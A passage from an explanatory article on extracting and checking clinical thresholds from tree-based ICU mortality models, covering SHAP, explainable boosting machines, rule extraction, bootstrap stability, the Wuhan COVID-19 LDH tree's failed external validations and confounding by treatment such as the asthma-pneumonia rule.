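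Where the plot crosses zero, the variable leaves the prediction at the average for the comparison patients. The crossing point depends on who those patients are, so it does not show the value at which a measurement becomes dangerous. Suppose a model adds 0.2 percentage points of risk for each year of age, with no threshold. The plot crosses zero at the comparison patients' average age, which might be 62 in one unit and 70 in another. A 66-year-old's age then counts towards death in the first unit and towards survival in the second, although the model predicts the same risk in both.

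A clinical cut-off marks the point where clinicians should act differently, and that point depends on the patient's total risk and on what treatment can achieve. A patient exactly at the zero crossing could have a total risk of 3% or 60%.

#### What SHAP can reveal

SHAP is more useful for finding out that a model has learned something odd. Stenwig, Salvi and colleagues (2022), in *Comparative analysis of explainable machine learning prediction models for hospital mortality*, trained four models on the same eICU data. Three ranked patients about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.855 to 0.871. For one patient with a temperature of 40.6°C, SHAP showed the fever as the second strongest factor favouring survival in both the logistic regression and the random forest, a problem the AUROCs did not reveal. The logistic regression result may be due to its straight-line fit, because if low temperatures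 raise the predicted risk of death, high temperatures must lower it. That does not explain the random forest result.

Liao and Aagaard (2025) also used eICU but report more agreement in *Translating Machine Learning Interpretability into Clinical Insights for ICU Mortality Prediction*. The same leading predictors, including lactate, arterial pH and body temperature, came up across two models and several explanation methods. Both findings can be true, because models may agree that temperature matters and still disagree about whether a fever raises or lowers the risk. A threshold rule has to state that direction, which a ranking of variables cannot show.

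### Risk curves from an explainable boosting machine

An EBM doesn't explain an existing boosted model. It replaces it with one that people can read. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, describe a model of the form

log-odds of death = constant + f₁(respiratory rate) + f₂(urea) + f₃(age) + …

Each f can be plotted as a curve. The software stores each curve as a lookup table and, for each patient, adds the matching entries to a constant. For example, if the constant is −2.2 (a risk of 10%), a respiratory rate of 26 that adds 1.1 and a urea of 14 that adds 0.9 bring the total to −0.2 (a risk of 45%).

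The curves come from boosting in which each tree may use only one variable, as *Accuracy, Interpretability, and Differential Privacy via Explainable Boosting* (2021) explains, whereas an ordinary boosted model searches all variables for the best next split. The first small tree in an EBM uses respiratory rate, the second urea, the third age, and so on through the list, and then the cycle repeats. The learning rate is very low, so the order of the variables makes little difference. When training ends, the software adds up each variable's trees to form that variable's curve. It usually repeats the whole process on different subsamples of patients and averages the curves, as *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes.

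Each tree in an EBM adds a small step to the curve for its feature. Suppose 200 respiratory-rate trees each add a step of 0.005. If they all cut at 24, the curve jumps there by 1 in log-odds, which multiplies the odds of death by about 2.7. If their cuts are spread between 18 and 30, the curve rises by the same amount but gradually. An EBM can therefore show whether the data contain a sharp threshold. A single tree can't, because it has to put its cut somewhere even when risk rises smoothly.

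A jump still needs an explanation, which may have nothing to do with the body. In *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data*, Chen, Tan and colleagues (2023) found that predicted ICU mortality dropped sharply at a P/F ratio of about 323 and was higher on either side. SOFA uses this oxygen ratio, and a low value means the lungs are working badly. About 60% of the patients had no measurement, generally because staff could see that they were getting enough oxygen. Their missing values had been filled in with the average of the measured ones, 323.6. Predicted risk dropped there because a large group of fairly healthy patients all had that number.

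Patients with a measured ratio near 323 were at higher risk than the model predicted. The drop in predicted risk at this value hardly affects the model's accuracy, because the prediction is right for the much larger group with missing values. The value is also close to the cut-point of 300 in the revised SOFA, so a clinician who saw "risk falls at 323" might accept it as roughly the textbook threshold.

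Two common, more sophisticated ways of filling the gaps did not solve the problem. They estimate a missing value from the patient's other results or from similar patients, and they gave many of these healthy patients low P/F ratios. This lowered the predicted risk for patients whose lungs really were failing. They also added small spikes to the urea curve.

Chen and colleagues wrote a program that looks for suspicious spikes at a variable's average. It flagged 4 of 13 continuous variables in the same ICU dataset. Treatment can also bend a curve or put a jump in it. These effects are harder to detect, and a later section covers them.

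An EBM's main weakness is that it captures few or no interactions between variables. In the invented ICU, the tree uses urea only for patients who breathe fast. A basic EBM has to add the same amount to patients' log-odds for a given high urea, however fast they breathe. The software can include selected pairs of variables as heat maps, which restores some interactions but gives the reader more to study. The curves also have the zero-crossing problem, because the software usually shifts each one so that its average over the training patients is zero.

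### Extracting a few rules from many trees

Rule extraction starts with the finished trees and keeps only the most useful paths. An older method, RuleFit, turns every path into a candidate rule, then uses a penalised regression (LASSO) to set most of the rules' weights to zero. RuleFit does not shorten the paths, so deep trees produce long rules.

Liu, Mazumder and Radchenko also allow a path to end early, so a path that tests respiratory rate, urea and age can become a rule about respiratory rate alone. Their algorithm chooses the stopping points and weights that give the smallest squared error within a fixed limit, such as ten rules. On 25 public datasets from outside intensive care, its advantage over the best earlier method grew from about 8% with trees of depth three to about 50% with trees of depth seven.

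#### Ten rules for length of stay

They tried the method on 21,023 ICU admissions from MIMIC-III, all of patients aged 18 to 65. The task was to predict the total ICU stay from 217 variables, mostly from the first 24 hours. They measured accuracy by R-squared, the share of the variation in length of stay that a model accounts for, in the 30% of admissions they had held back:

| Model | R-squared |
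|---|---|
| Linear regression with LASSO | 0.19 |
| Single decision tree | 0.21 |
| Ten extracted rules | 0.31 |
| 1,000 boosted trees of depth three | 0.32 |

The ten rules kept nearly all of the boosted model's accuracy, which is better than the method usually does. In a typical public dataset, ten rules lost about 10% of the original R-squared. Even the full model left two-thirds of the variation unexplained, so neither it nor the rules would help much in predicting when a particular bed will become free.

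Five of the rules give a sense of the result:

| Rule | Effect on predicted stay |
|---|---|
| Ventilator, at least 9 diagnosis codes, and at least 10 tidal-volume readings | +2.93 days |
| Ventilator, first ICU not the cardiac surgery unit, and no non-invasive ventilation | +2.35 days |
| Ventilator, average respiratory rate above 20.85, and no metastatic cancer | +1.65 days |
| Highest plateau pressure at most 23.35 | −1.82 days |
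| At most 7 diagnosis codes | −0.85 days |

These effects can be added together, unlike the readmission rates in the Leiden rules. A patient who meets the first three rules has a predicted stay 6.93 days above the average, before counting the other seven. The "+1.65 days" for the third rule is not how much longer patients who meet it stay, because they all use a ventilator and many will also meet other ventilator rules.

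Four of the ten rules depend on the number of diagnosis codes. Liu, Mazumder and Radchenko describe this as diagnostic complexity at admission, but the codes in MIMIC are billing codes that hospitals assign after the patient has left, so a clinician could not apply those rules at 24 hours. The comparison between 0.31 and 0.32 is still fair because the boosted model had the same variables available, but both models would probably do worse in real use. The first rule also relies on a measurement count, which raises separate problems. Only patients on a ventilator have a plateau pressure, so the meaning of the plateau-pressure rule depends on how the data represent everybody else.

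#### Adding clinicians' judgement

In *Expert Augmented Prediction of Circulatory and Respiratory Instability from High Resolution Vital Signs*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) had clinicians revise the extracted rules. The aim was to warn of dangerously low blood pressure or oxygen within the next three hours. The data came from 1,702 patients at a hospital in Guangzhou, China, whose monitors recorded heart rate, blood pressure, respiratory rate and oxygen saturation every second.

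They extracted the rules from a random forest, not a boosted model. XGBoost had ranked patients slightly better in MIMIC-III (an AUROC of 0.852 against 0.832), but the team judged the forest suitable for extracting rules and adding expert knowledge. The extraction step would be much the same for boosted trees. It went as follows:

1. The forest produced 3,198 candidate rules.
2. LASSO cut these to 389.
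3. Three clinicians scored each rule from 1 (poor fit with clinical knowledge) to 3 (good fit). The team dropped rules that scored 1 and were also in the least accurate third.
4. A panel of 15 clinicians looked at the patients who had triggered each of the remaining 180 rules, and changed or added conditions.
5. A computer search then chose new thresholds for the revised rules.

The third step cannot account for all 209 removed rules, since a third of 389 is about 130. The team also removed rules that described the same vital sign as both rising and falling, which may explain the rest.

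In MIMIC-III, which the team had not used for development, the final system had an F1 score of 0.53. F1 combines the share of alerts that are correct with the share of events caught. The forest that the rules came from scored lower, at 0.48, with its alarm cut-off chosen to maximise F1. It is unclear how much the clinicians contributed to the improvement, because the computer search reset the thresholds after they had finished. The team compared the rules with XGBoost only at its default cut-off of 0.5, which is often a poor choice for rare events.

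The rules had a higher F1 score than the forest but gave later warnings. They caught 1,045 of 2,529 events, typically 20 minutes ahead. The forest, at the cut-off with its best F1 score, caught 1,109, typically 40 minutes ahead, but with more false alarms. More than 70% of the rules' alerts were correct, and there was only about one alert per 20 patient-hours. A busy unit might well prefer fewer false alarms, even though the rules miss more events, but the F1 score does not account for the shorter warning time.

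The 180 rules are also hard to read because each has about nine conditions, which makes roughly 1,600 in all. Many of the conditions set a threshold on a trend statistic that bedside staff don't use, such as a blood-pressure z-value below −10. The team therefore grouped the rules under nine plain descriptions, such as "heart rate increase with blood pressure decrease", which appear as arrows beside the monitor traces. The arrows are easy to read because they omit the thresholds, but a clinician can open a panel to see the full rule.

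### A small tree that imitates the large model

A surrogate tree is the simplest option to build. The analyst runs the boosted model on every patient, then grows one small tree to match the model's predicted risks instead of the actual outcomes, a method also called distillation. Predicted risks are easier to learn from than actual outcomes because a risk of 0.35 carries more information than the fact that a patient survived. The analyst can also create artificial patients and label them with the boosted model.

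The surrogate's thresholds describe the boosted model, which itself describes the patients, so errors can enter at either step. Suppose the surrogate has a group "respiratory rate at least 24 and urea at least 12" with an average predicted risk of 0.48. Within that group, the boosted model may give one patient 0.15 and another 0.85. If the screen shows the first patient's 0.15 next to the surrogate's rule, the rule contradicts the prediction it is supposed to explain.

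Developers should report both the surrogate's fidelity, meaning how closely it matches the large model, and how well it predicts outcomes, because a surrogate can closely match a bad model. It can also match the model well on average but poorly for the small group of very ill patients for whom staff most want an explanation.

The evidence on surrogates is limited and comes from outside intensive care. On 25 public datasets, Liu, Mazumder and Radchenko found that extracted rules generally predicted outcomes better than surrogate trees of the same size, with 5 to 30 rules. This is probably because the effects of several extracted rules can be added together for the same case, while a single tree puts each case in only one group. The comparison measured accuracy, not fidelity, so it doesn't show which method represents the boosted model more faithfully.

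### Readable by design or explained afterwards

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University and a co-author of Chen and colleagues' study, has argued since 2019 that people should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining unreadable ones. Her main argument is that any explanation simpler than the model must be wrong for some patients, and the doctor cannot tell which. She reasons that an explanation that matched the model in every case would amount to the model itself. She also disputes that readable models are much less accurate when the data are meaningful measurements, as most ICU data are.

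There are good arguments for explaining a model after it is built. Stenwig and colleagues consider SHAP promising because it shows developers how a model treats each variable, as in their example of the feverish patient. Even an incomplete explanation can expose a fault. Some explanations can also be made exact. Peixoto Chagas et al. point out that the trees in an XGBoost model can be written as logical formulas, which a program can use to check whether a short rule guarantees the model's prediction for every patient who satisfies it. And a model that is readable in principle may be too long for anyone to read, as the 1,600 conditions in Guangzhou show.

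The dispute would matter less if readable models were always as accurate. Recent ICU comparisons put the cost somewhere between almost nothing and about 0.05 of AUROC:

| Outcome | Readable model | Boosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Death in the ICU (eICU) | SOFA-style score with new cut-points: AUROC 0.811 | 0.818 |
| Death in hospital (small eICU sample) | Logistic regression: AUROC 0.823 | 0.855 |
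| Readmission (Leiden) | Five rules: AUROC 0.705 | 0.752 |
| Total ICU stay (MIMIC-III) | Ten rules: R-squared 0.31 | 0.32 |

The second row comes from *Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions* (2026), which used only 2,353 ICU stays with 191 deaths. The confidence intervals overlap heavily, and the order of the models reverses on the area under the precision-recall curve, which reflects the share of alarms that are correct as the model catches more of the deaths. Logistic regression scored 0.345 on this measure and XGBoost scored 0.332. A team worried about false alarms would have no reason here to choose the boosted model.

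By contrast, *Diagnosis-based mortality prediction for intensive care unit patients via transfer learning* (2025), a larger study, found that linear models were generally less accurate than XGBoost across the diagnostic groups in eICU. It still recommends linear models where readability matters, and found that borrowing information from other diagnostic groups improved both kinds of model.

In Nori and colleagues' original tests, EBMs with default settings had an AUROC at least equal to XGBoost's on four of five datasets and 0.006 lower on the fifth, but none of those datasets came from an ICU.

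The choice of readable model can affect predictive performance more than the choice between a readable model and a boosted one. For length of stay, moving from a single tree to ten extracted rules raised R-squared by 0.10, and moving from the rules to 1,000 trees added only 0.01. A developer who compares XGBoost with one decision tree and concludes that readable models predict much worse may have picked a poor readable model.

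Rudin's argument about fidelity seems right to me for anything shown at the bedside. A nurse who sees a risk and a reason can't check whether the reason applies to this patient. SHAP is better suited to developers, who can look at thousands of predictions and investigate the strange ones. When the accuracy gap is around 0.01, I see little justification for showing staff a boosted model's risk with an approximate reason.

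Readmission is a harder case, because a gap of 0.05 could mean a noticeable number of missed patients. A team can still start by extracting rules and testing them as a standalone model. If the rules predict well enough, the hospital can use them instead of the boosted model to calculate the risk, and they will then show exactly how each prediction was made.

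## Whether a threshold holds up in new samples and other hospitals

Every method derives its threshold from one particular group of patients. A slightly different group may give a different threshold, and the same threshold may work badly in another hospital. Developers can use their existing data to estimate how much a threshold would vary between samples, but they need data from new patients to find out whether it works elsewhere.

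### Why a cut-point moves

In the invented ICU, a respiratory-rate cut at 22 lowers Gini impurity almost as much as the winning cut at 24:

| Cut | Deaths at or above the cut | Deaths below the cut | Fall in impurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 72 of 300 (24%) | 28 of 700 (4%) | 0.017 |
| 24 | 60 of 200 (30%) | 40 of 800 (5%) | 0.020 |

The cut at 22 would beat the cut at 24 if five of the patients who died had a recorded rate of 22 instead of 24. Someone who counts breaths for 30 seconds and doubles the result makes this error by missing one breath. Chance differences in who gets admitted can also change which cut is better. Across samples of 1,000 patients with the same underlying risks, 22 would beat 24 in about one sample in seven.

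A new first split also affects every split below it. The algorithm would look for the next split among 300 patients instead of 200, so the urea threshold might move from 12 to 9, or age might replace urea. Two analysts with nearly the same data could get trees with no rule in common.

The predictions usually change much less than the rules. Either cut puts a patient breathing 32 times a minute on the high-risk side and one breathing 14 times a minute on the low-risk side. The AUROC can stay almost the same while the thresholds move, so a good AUROC is not evidence that a threshold is stable.

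Searching for the best cut also makes that cut look better than it is. If urea had no connection with death, a single cut chosen in advance would still pass a conventional significance test 5% of the time by chance. An algorithm that tries 20 cuts and keeps the best would find a "significant" threshold several times as often. This bias is milder for real predictors, but the gap between the 5% and 30% death rates will probably still be smaller in the next 1,000 patients. Developers can avoid the bias by reporting death rates in patients whose data played no part in choosing the cut.

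### What a single cut throws away

After the first split, the tree assigns a risk of 5% to a patient breathing 23 times a minute and a risk of 30% to patients breathing 25 or 40 times a minute.

The data do not support such a sharp jump. The table implies that 12 of the 100 patients breathing 22 or 23 times a minute died, but the tree gives them a risk of 5% because it averages them with 700 slower-breathing patients, of whom 4% died. If a patient's rate drifts from 23 to 25 over an hour, the predicted risk rises sixfold, although the patient's condition may have changed little.

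Reducing a measurement to a threshold can lose much of its information. If the measurement follows a bell curve and the outcome rises with it in a straight line, "above or below the median" explains only 2/π, or 64%, of the variation that the full measurement explains. A cut that puts 20% of patients on the high side, as 24 does here, explains about 49%. A tree can recover some of the loss by cutting the same variable again, but this makes the rules longer and leaves fewer patients in each group.

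There is still a good case for cut-points. A nurse can remember "24" and apply it in seconds without a computer. Two nurses who see the same patient will call the doctor at the same value, and the hospital can check afterwards whether they did. Many decisions are yes-or-no, so someone has to choose a cut-point.

These advantages don't require the model to apply a threshold to every measurement. The model can calculate a risk from the full values, and the hospital can then set one threshold on that risk. This requires software at the bedside. Without it, dividing each variable into several bands, as APACHE II does, loses less information than a single threshold. A single threshold is easier to defend as a signal to check on the patient than as a statement of risk, especially for a patient close to the threshold.

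### How to check a threshold

A developer can test the stability of a rule with the bootstrap, which imitates drawing new samples by resampling the old one. A full check has five steps:

1. Pick 1,000 patients at random from the original 1,000, putting each one back before the next draw. Some patients appear several times, and about 37% do not appear at all.
2. Grow a new tree on this sample, repeating every choice that the data influenced, including the selection of variables and the pruning. Do this about 1,000 times.
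3. Report how often each variable appears and where it cuts. A useful report might read: "Respiratory rate was the first split in 81% of trees, and 95% of its cuts fell between 21 and 27."
4. Check the calibration of each final group, meaning whether the printed risk matches the death rate among patients who had no part in building the tree. If a rule promises 50% and 18 of 60 new patients die, the observed risk is 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 18% to 42%. The printed risk is too high.
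5. Fix the rule, including its units and landmark time, and carry out an external validation.

An external test needs enough patients to show whether a model works outside the data used to build it. *Development and validation of prognosis model of mortality risk*, a study of COVID-19 patients in Wuhan, selected its predictors using 500 bootstrap samples. The resulting regression model had an AUROC of 0.95 in the 292 patients used to build it and 0.61 in 13 new patients, who were too few to confirm or refute the model.

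#### Two recent examples

In *Machine learning, whole genome sequencing, and Mendelian randomization*, Lantieri, Croci and colleagues (2026) refitted a small tree thousands of times to blood results from 143 Italian COVID-19 patients. Of these, 99 had needed help with breathing and 44 had never needed hospital admission. Each refit used a random 70% of the patients, which serves much the same purpose as a bootstrap sample. C-reactive protein (CRP), which rises with inflammation, always ranked first. This is good evidence that CRP separates these two groups.

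The cut-point itself is much less certain. Over 5,000 refits, the average cut was 2.18 mg/dL, with a 95% interval of 2.13 to 2.24. That interval describes the average over all refits, so it narrows with more refits even if no new patients join the study. The individual cuts clustered around 1.7 and 4.0 mg/dL. An average of 2.18 suggests that roughly four in five refits cut near the lower value and one in five near the higher. Lantieri and colleagues propose 2.18 as the line between mild and severe disease, but few trees can have used that value, so reporting the two clusters would be more informative for clinicians.

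In the calibration plot, averaged over 1,000 trees, the predicted probabilities were about right at the extremes, and few fell in between. The study had no external cohort. It also compared people at opposite ends of the disease spectrum, who are easier to tell apart than patients in an ICU.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning–Augmented Traditional Analysis of Lactate vs Lactate-to-Albumin Ratio*, report an interval for the threshold itself. In 3,637 eICU patients with sepsis who had spent at least 48 hours in the ICU, they found a lactate threshold of 5.6 mmol/L for death in hospital within 28 days. Across 500 bootstrap samples, the median threshold was 5.1 mmol/L, with an interval of 4.5 to 5.6, so the published threshold equals the interval's upper limit.

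This threshold comes from a survival regression and marks a change in slope. Below 5.6, each extra unit of lactate raised the rate of death by about 25%. Above 5.6, there was no clear further rise. A clinician might read "lactate threshold 5.6" as the point where danger begins, when it is closer to the point where risk stops rising. A narrow interval shows that the number is repeatable but doesn't explain what it marks.

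The same study shows why calibration should be checked separately. The team also trained nine prediction models on the eICU patients, 18.3% of whom died in hospital, and tested them on MIMIC-IV patients, 29.5% of whom died. The AUROC of logistic regression did not fall (0.699 in eICU and 0.723 in MIMIC-IV), but the models tended to underestimate the risk of death in the new hospital. Similarly, a rule can still identify the sicker patients when the risk percentage reported with it is wrong. The team did not test the lactate threshold in MIMIC-IV.

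A more basic limit of the bootstrap is that every resample comes from the same hospital, with the same laboratory and habits of care, so any distortion in the original records carries over to all of them. A threshold can therefore recur in every refit and still reflect how doctors treated the patients.

### The Wuhan COVID-19 tree

A small decision tree from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic shows that a rule can be easy to read and still be unreliable. Yan, Zhang and colleagues published the tree in 2020 in *An interpretable mortality prediction model for COVID-19 patients*. They used XGBoost to rank the blood tests of patients at Tongji Hospital in Wuhan, then trained a single tree on the top three: lactate dehydrogenase (LDH), an enzyme that leaks from damaged cells; CRP; and the percentage of white blood cells that are lymphocytes, which often falls in severe infection.

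The main rule predicted death for patients with LDH above 365 U/L. Patients below that level went on to further tests, including a CRP cutoff of 41.2 mg/L. The training data covered 375 patients admitted up to 18 February 2020, 174 of whom died. The test data covered 110 patients from the next six days at the same hospital, 13 of whom died.

In the test, the tree was right about every patient it predicted would survive and 81% of those it predicted would die. The team reported over 90% accuracy in predicting outcomes more than ten days ahead. The review *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods in Combating Pandemics* (2021) argues that accuracy is a poor measure here because 88% of the test patients survived.

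The test also included too few deaths (13) to show how stable the tree was. Retraining the same kind of tree on 1,000 random subsets of the training patients produces trees that identify anywhere from 8 to all 13 of the deaths in the same test group.

#### When the blood was taken

Much of the tree's accuracy comes from the timing of the samples. Yan and colleagues built it on each patient's last complete blood sample. Most results have recovered shortly before discharge, and many are extreme shortly before death, so the two groups are easy to separate. Clinicians can't know in advance which blood test will be the last, so the tree has no usable landmark time. The ten-day figure came from applying the finished tree to earlier samples.

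Ferreira (2022), in *Time-to-event assessment for the discovery of the proper prognostic value*, reanalysed the Wuhan data and divided patients at the median of each test:

| Samples used | LDH cut-off (U/L) | Died, LDH above | Died, LDH below |
|---|---|---|---|
| First after admission | 328 | 73% | 9% |
| Last before death or discharge | 261 | 73% | 0% |
| Patients under 62, any time | 232.5 | 36% | 0% |
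| Patients 62 or over, any time | 470 | 99% | 60% |

These medians show how far LDH values shift with timing and age, but not where a tree would split, because a median is not the best cut-point. A 70-year-old and a 40-year-old who each have an LDH of 300 are both below 365, but the table suggests that their risks are very different.

Trees can also change with timing. *Reliable and Interpretable Mortality Prediction With Strong Foresight in COVID-19 Patients*, which used data from patients in China and Germany, built separate trees for different points in patients' stays in a Wuhan cohort. The tree for the final samples was simpler than the one for admission.

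#### What happened in other hospitals

Makhija, Bhatia and colleagues tested the tree on patients from two hospitals in New Delhi (*Challenges in the application of a mortality prediction model for COVID-19 patients*, 2021). Of 841 patients, only 120 had all three test results. Among those 120, the tree correctly classified 22 of the 25 who died but only 62 of the 95 who survived. Of the 55 patients it predicted would die, 22 (40%) did, compared with 81% in Wuhan.

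Among survivors, the tree made most of its errors on the severely ill, for whom an ICU would most need it to be right. It predicted death for 20 of the 30 severely ill survivors, but classified 21 of the 23 mildly ill survivors correctly. The sample is small, and patients who got all three tests may differ from those who did not. Even so, it would be dangerous to allocate beds using a rule that wrongly predicts death for most severely ill survivors.

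The Delhi team also found that whether an LDH of 365 U/L is high depends on the test kit. Laboratories use two kinds, and Wuhan probably used the one with a normal range of about 135 to 250 U/L. The kit in Delhi has a normal range of 240 to 480 U/L, so 365 is an ordinary result there. Makhija and colleagues converted their values before applying the tree.

Without a conversion, the printed rule would have predicted death for at least half of the 44 Italian patients who never needed hospital. Their median LDH was 386, and the laboratory that Lantieri and colleagues used has a normal range of 208 to 378.

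Other groups tested the tree and published their results in the same journal as the original. According to Makhija and colleagues, a Dutch team found that it predicted severity well but not death, roughly the opposite of the result in Delhi. Barish and colleagues, in *External validation demonstrates limited clinical utility of the interpretable mortality prediction model* (2021), found that it did not work for sorting patients at admission, even in the Wuhan data, and did not carry over to patients from 12 hospitals in New York. Dupuis and colleagues tried it in intensive care and reported "limited applicability". The journal also published a reply from the Wuhan team in 2021.

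Together, these results are strong evidence against using the tree at admission or in an ICU. They are weaker evidence against the three blood tests, which may still be informative when a model uses them at the right time and in the right units.

Models developed in one country sometimes work in another. Galanter, Rodríguez-Fernández and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting clinical outcomes among hospitalized COVID-19 patients*, tested eight published models, all developed on Chinese patients, on 207 patients in Chicago. The AUROCs ranged from 0.68 to 0.89. The best model used three variables and did at least as well as the hospital's own mortality model, which reached 0.84. However, the models could not make a prediction for 27% of patients on average, because laboratory results were missing. A good AUROC also does not show that a cut-point would hold in another hospital.

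Refitting a model to local patients does not guarantee success either. *Prognostic value of serum/plasma neurofilament light chain for COVID‐19‐associated mortality* describes a new model built from age, sex, LDH, CRP and lymphocytes. Its AUROC was 0.91 in the patients used to build it and 0.88 in the earliest samples from a second group. In a third group it was 0.60, with a confidence interval that included 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

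### Equally accurate trees that tell different stories

Suppose that in the invented ICU, 190 patients had an oxygen saturation below 92%, and 57 of them died. A split there leaves an impurity of 0.161, almost the same as the 0.160 for respiratory rate, so a handful of different patients can change which variable the tree splits on first. Clinicians see only the resulting tree, and its first split affects what they infer. Low oxygen saturation suggests a lung problem, while fast breathing could equally suggest failing kidneys, because patients breathe faster when acid builds up in the blood.

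This happens because very ill patients have many abnormal results at once, so several variables can stand in for one another. Leo Breiman, who co-invented CART, called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime.

The Wuhan data could support many rules other than the tree's. Ferreira found that 53 of the 74 blood tests separated patients with better survival from those with worse. Zhou, Chen and Lei (2020), in *Do not forget interaction*, fitted logistic regressions to the tree's three markers. LDH alone had an AUROC of 0.957 in cross-validation, and adding the other two raised it only to 0.966. CRP and lymphocytes add so little to LDH that other tests could probably replace them.

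Other teams chose different tests. *An Early Warning Tool for Predicting Mortality Risk of COVID-19 Patients* used the same data to build a five-variable score with an AUROC of 0.97. *A Hybrid Feature Selection Approach*, also based on patients from a Wuhan hospital, selected the INR, which measures how slowly blood clots; the share of large platelets; and D-dimer, which rises when clots break down. A doctor who saw LDH, CRP and lymphocytes might conclude that COVID-19 kills through tissue damage and inflammation, while one who saw the other three might blame blood clots and consider anticoagulants. All of these tests can predict death well, so accuracy alone cannot show which explanation is right, or whether both are.

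Zhou and colleagues also criticise the form of the tree's answer. The rule "LDH above 365: death" gives no probability, and it treats patients at 364 and 64 alike, though their risks may be very different. Their regression uses the same three tests and gives each patient a probability. It made two mistakes among the 110 test patients, so the tree's sharp cut-points brought no gain in accuracy here. Like the tree, the regression depends on samples from one hospital and would need the same checks elsewhere.

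When several trees predict equally well, developers can choose one based on tests that nearly every patient gets, that laboratories measure in the same way and that are available at the landmark time. In Delhi, six out of seven patients lacked at least one of the results the Wuhan tree needed. A slightly less accurate tree based on age, respiratory rate and oxygen saturation could probably have covered almost all of them.

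## When a split reflects treatment and not physiology

A stable threshold can still mislead, because whether a patient in the records died depended on both how ill they were and how the staff treated them. If the staff treated one group much more intensively, that group can have a low death rate even though its members were in the most danger. This distortion, called confounding by treatment, is harder to catch than an unstable cut-point because collecting data from more patients does not remove it.

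### The asthma rule

The best-known example is a rule that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the large American project of the mid-1990s that produced it. The project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. A neural network was the most accurate model, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression. The asthma rule came from a rule-learning program, which was less accurate than the neural network but produced output that people could read.

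The project's doctors regarded asthma as a serious risk factor in pneumonia. According to Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, they nevertheless concluded that the rule linking asthma to lower risk was probably a true pattern. People with asthma watch their breathing and come to hospital sooner. Staff then treat them as high-risk patients, often in the ICU, and this care is effective enough that they die less often than other pneumonia patients. The rule summarized the records accurately, but the project wanted to use it to decide whom to admit, and sending asthmatics home as low-risk patients would have denied them the care that kept their risk low.

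The team decided not to use the neural network on patients. They were fairly sure that it had learned the asthma pattern too, and they knew several ways to repair that, such as retraining it without asthmatic patients. But they couldn't see what else it had learned. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive care, for instance, the network might have rated them low risk and recommended against admitting them. The team used logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma was protective, but they could see the weight on asthma and change it.

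Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a forerunner of the EBM on 14,199 patients from the same project, 10.9% of whom had died. The model had an AUROC of 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. Its curves again showed the asthma pattern. They also showed a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and the researchers suspected the same cause. Caruana's 2017 account adds heart disease to the list.

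The rule learner had produced no rules about chest pain or heart disease, so the original team had no way of knowing about the patterns involving these conditions. Their caution about the network was therefore justified. A few rules extracted from a boosted model can also miss such patterns. Clinicians could approve every extracted rule while the full model still gives patients with heart disease misleadingly low risk estimates.

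#### Is the care pathway the right explanation?

The explanation that patients with asthma arrived early and received aggressive care came from doctors' knowledge of their own hospitals, and the project did not measure it. The pattern is common. *Significant association between asthma and a lower risk of mortality* (2024), a meta-analysis of COVID-19 patients in Spain, found that the odds of death in hospital were 27% lower for those with asthma. In *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* (2021), 21.6% of 125 ICU patients with severe sepsis and stable asthma died within 28 days, compared with 34.4% of 2,327 without asthma. All patients in the 2021 study were in intensive care, so ICU admission cannot explain the difference, but earlier arrival could.

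Hospitals may also admit asthmatics with milder infections. Bramley, Skarbinski and colleagues (2013), in *Asthma in patients hospitalized with pandemic influenza A(H1N1)pdm09 virus infection*, studied 473 Americans hospitalized with influenza in 2009. Those with asthma were more often children and less likely to have pneumonia (37% against 47%) or need a ventilator (13% against 23%). A third, biological possibility is that the inflammation in asthma helps the body contain infections, which is the starting hypothesis of *Asthma is associated with a lower risk of sepsis and sepsis-related mortality* (2017).

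If the care pathway or selective admission explains the low death rate, that rate does not apply to an asthmatic whom the hospital sends home. Only the biological explanation would be a reason to worry less about asthmatic patients, and death rates in hospital records are not enough to distinguish it from the other two.

### How treatment reverses a risk curve

Suppose that in an ICU, untreated patients with a creatinine of 3 mg/dL have a 20% risk of death, and those with a creatinine of 4 mg/dL have a 30% risk. A treatment halves the risk at either level. A guideline recommends the treatment at 3.5 mg/dL or higher, so doctors give it to 10% of patients below that value and 90% of those at or above it.

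| Creatinine | Risk if untreated | Risk if treated | Share treated | Observed risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20% | 10% | 10% | 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 10% = 19% |
| 4 | 30% | 15% | 90% | 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 15% = 16.5% |

An accurate tree trained on these records will split at 3.5 and assign the sicker group the lower risk. Checks for unstable thresholds will not detect this problem. With enough patients, the cut will be the same in every bootstrap sample and the predicted risks will match the death rates in new patients. Both results will also hold at any hospital that follows the same guideline. But a patient with a creatinine of 4 who goes untreated has a 30% risk, almost twice what the rule gives.

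Treatment can make a split misleading without reversing the order of risk. If only half of the patients above 3.5 received the treatment, their observed risk would be 22.5%. The sicker group would still have the higher risk, but by 3.5 percentage points instead of the 10 expected without treatment. Clinicians could miss this distortion more easily than a reversed rule because the order of risk is what they expect.

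How closely doctors follow a guideline affects the shape of the risk curve. If they all start treatment at a creatinine of exactly 3.5, observed risk falls suddenly at that point. If they also weigh urine output, potassium and the patient's wishes, treatment becomes gradually more common as creatinine rises, and observed risk climbs to a peak and then declines.

### A search for jumps and reversals

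Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025), in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, used these shapes to search for confounding by treatment. Biological risk should usually change smoothly, so a sudden jump at a round number, or a decline in risk among sicker patients, may occur where doctors change what they do.

They first ran simulations to see which shapes treatment can produce. They combined four kinds of treatment benefit with strict or loose adherence to a threshold, which gave eight cases. All the resulting distortions were jumps or reversals.

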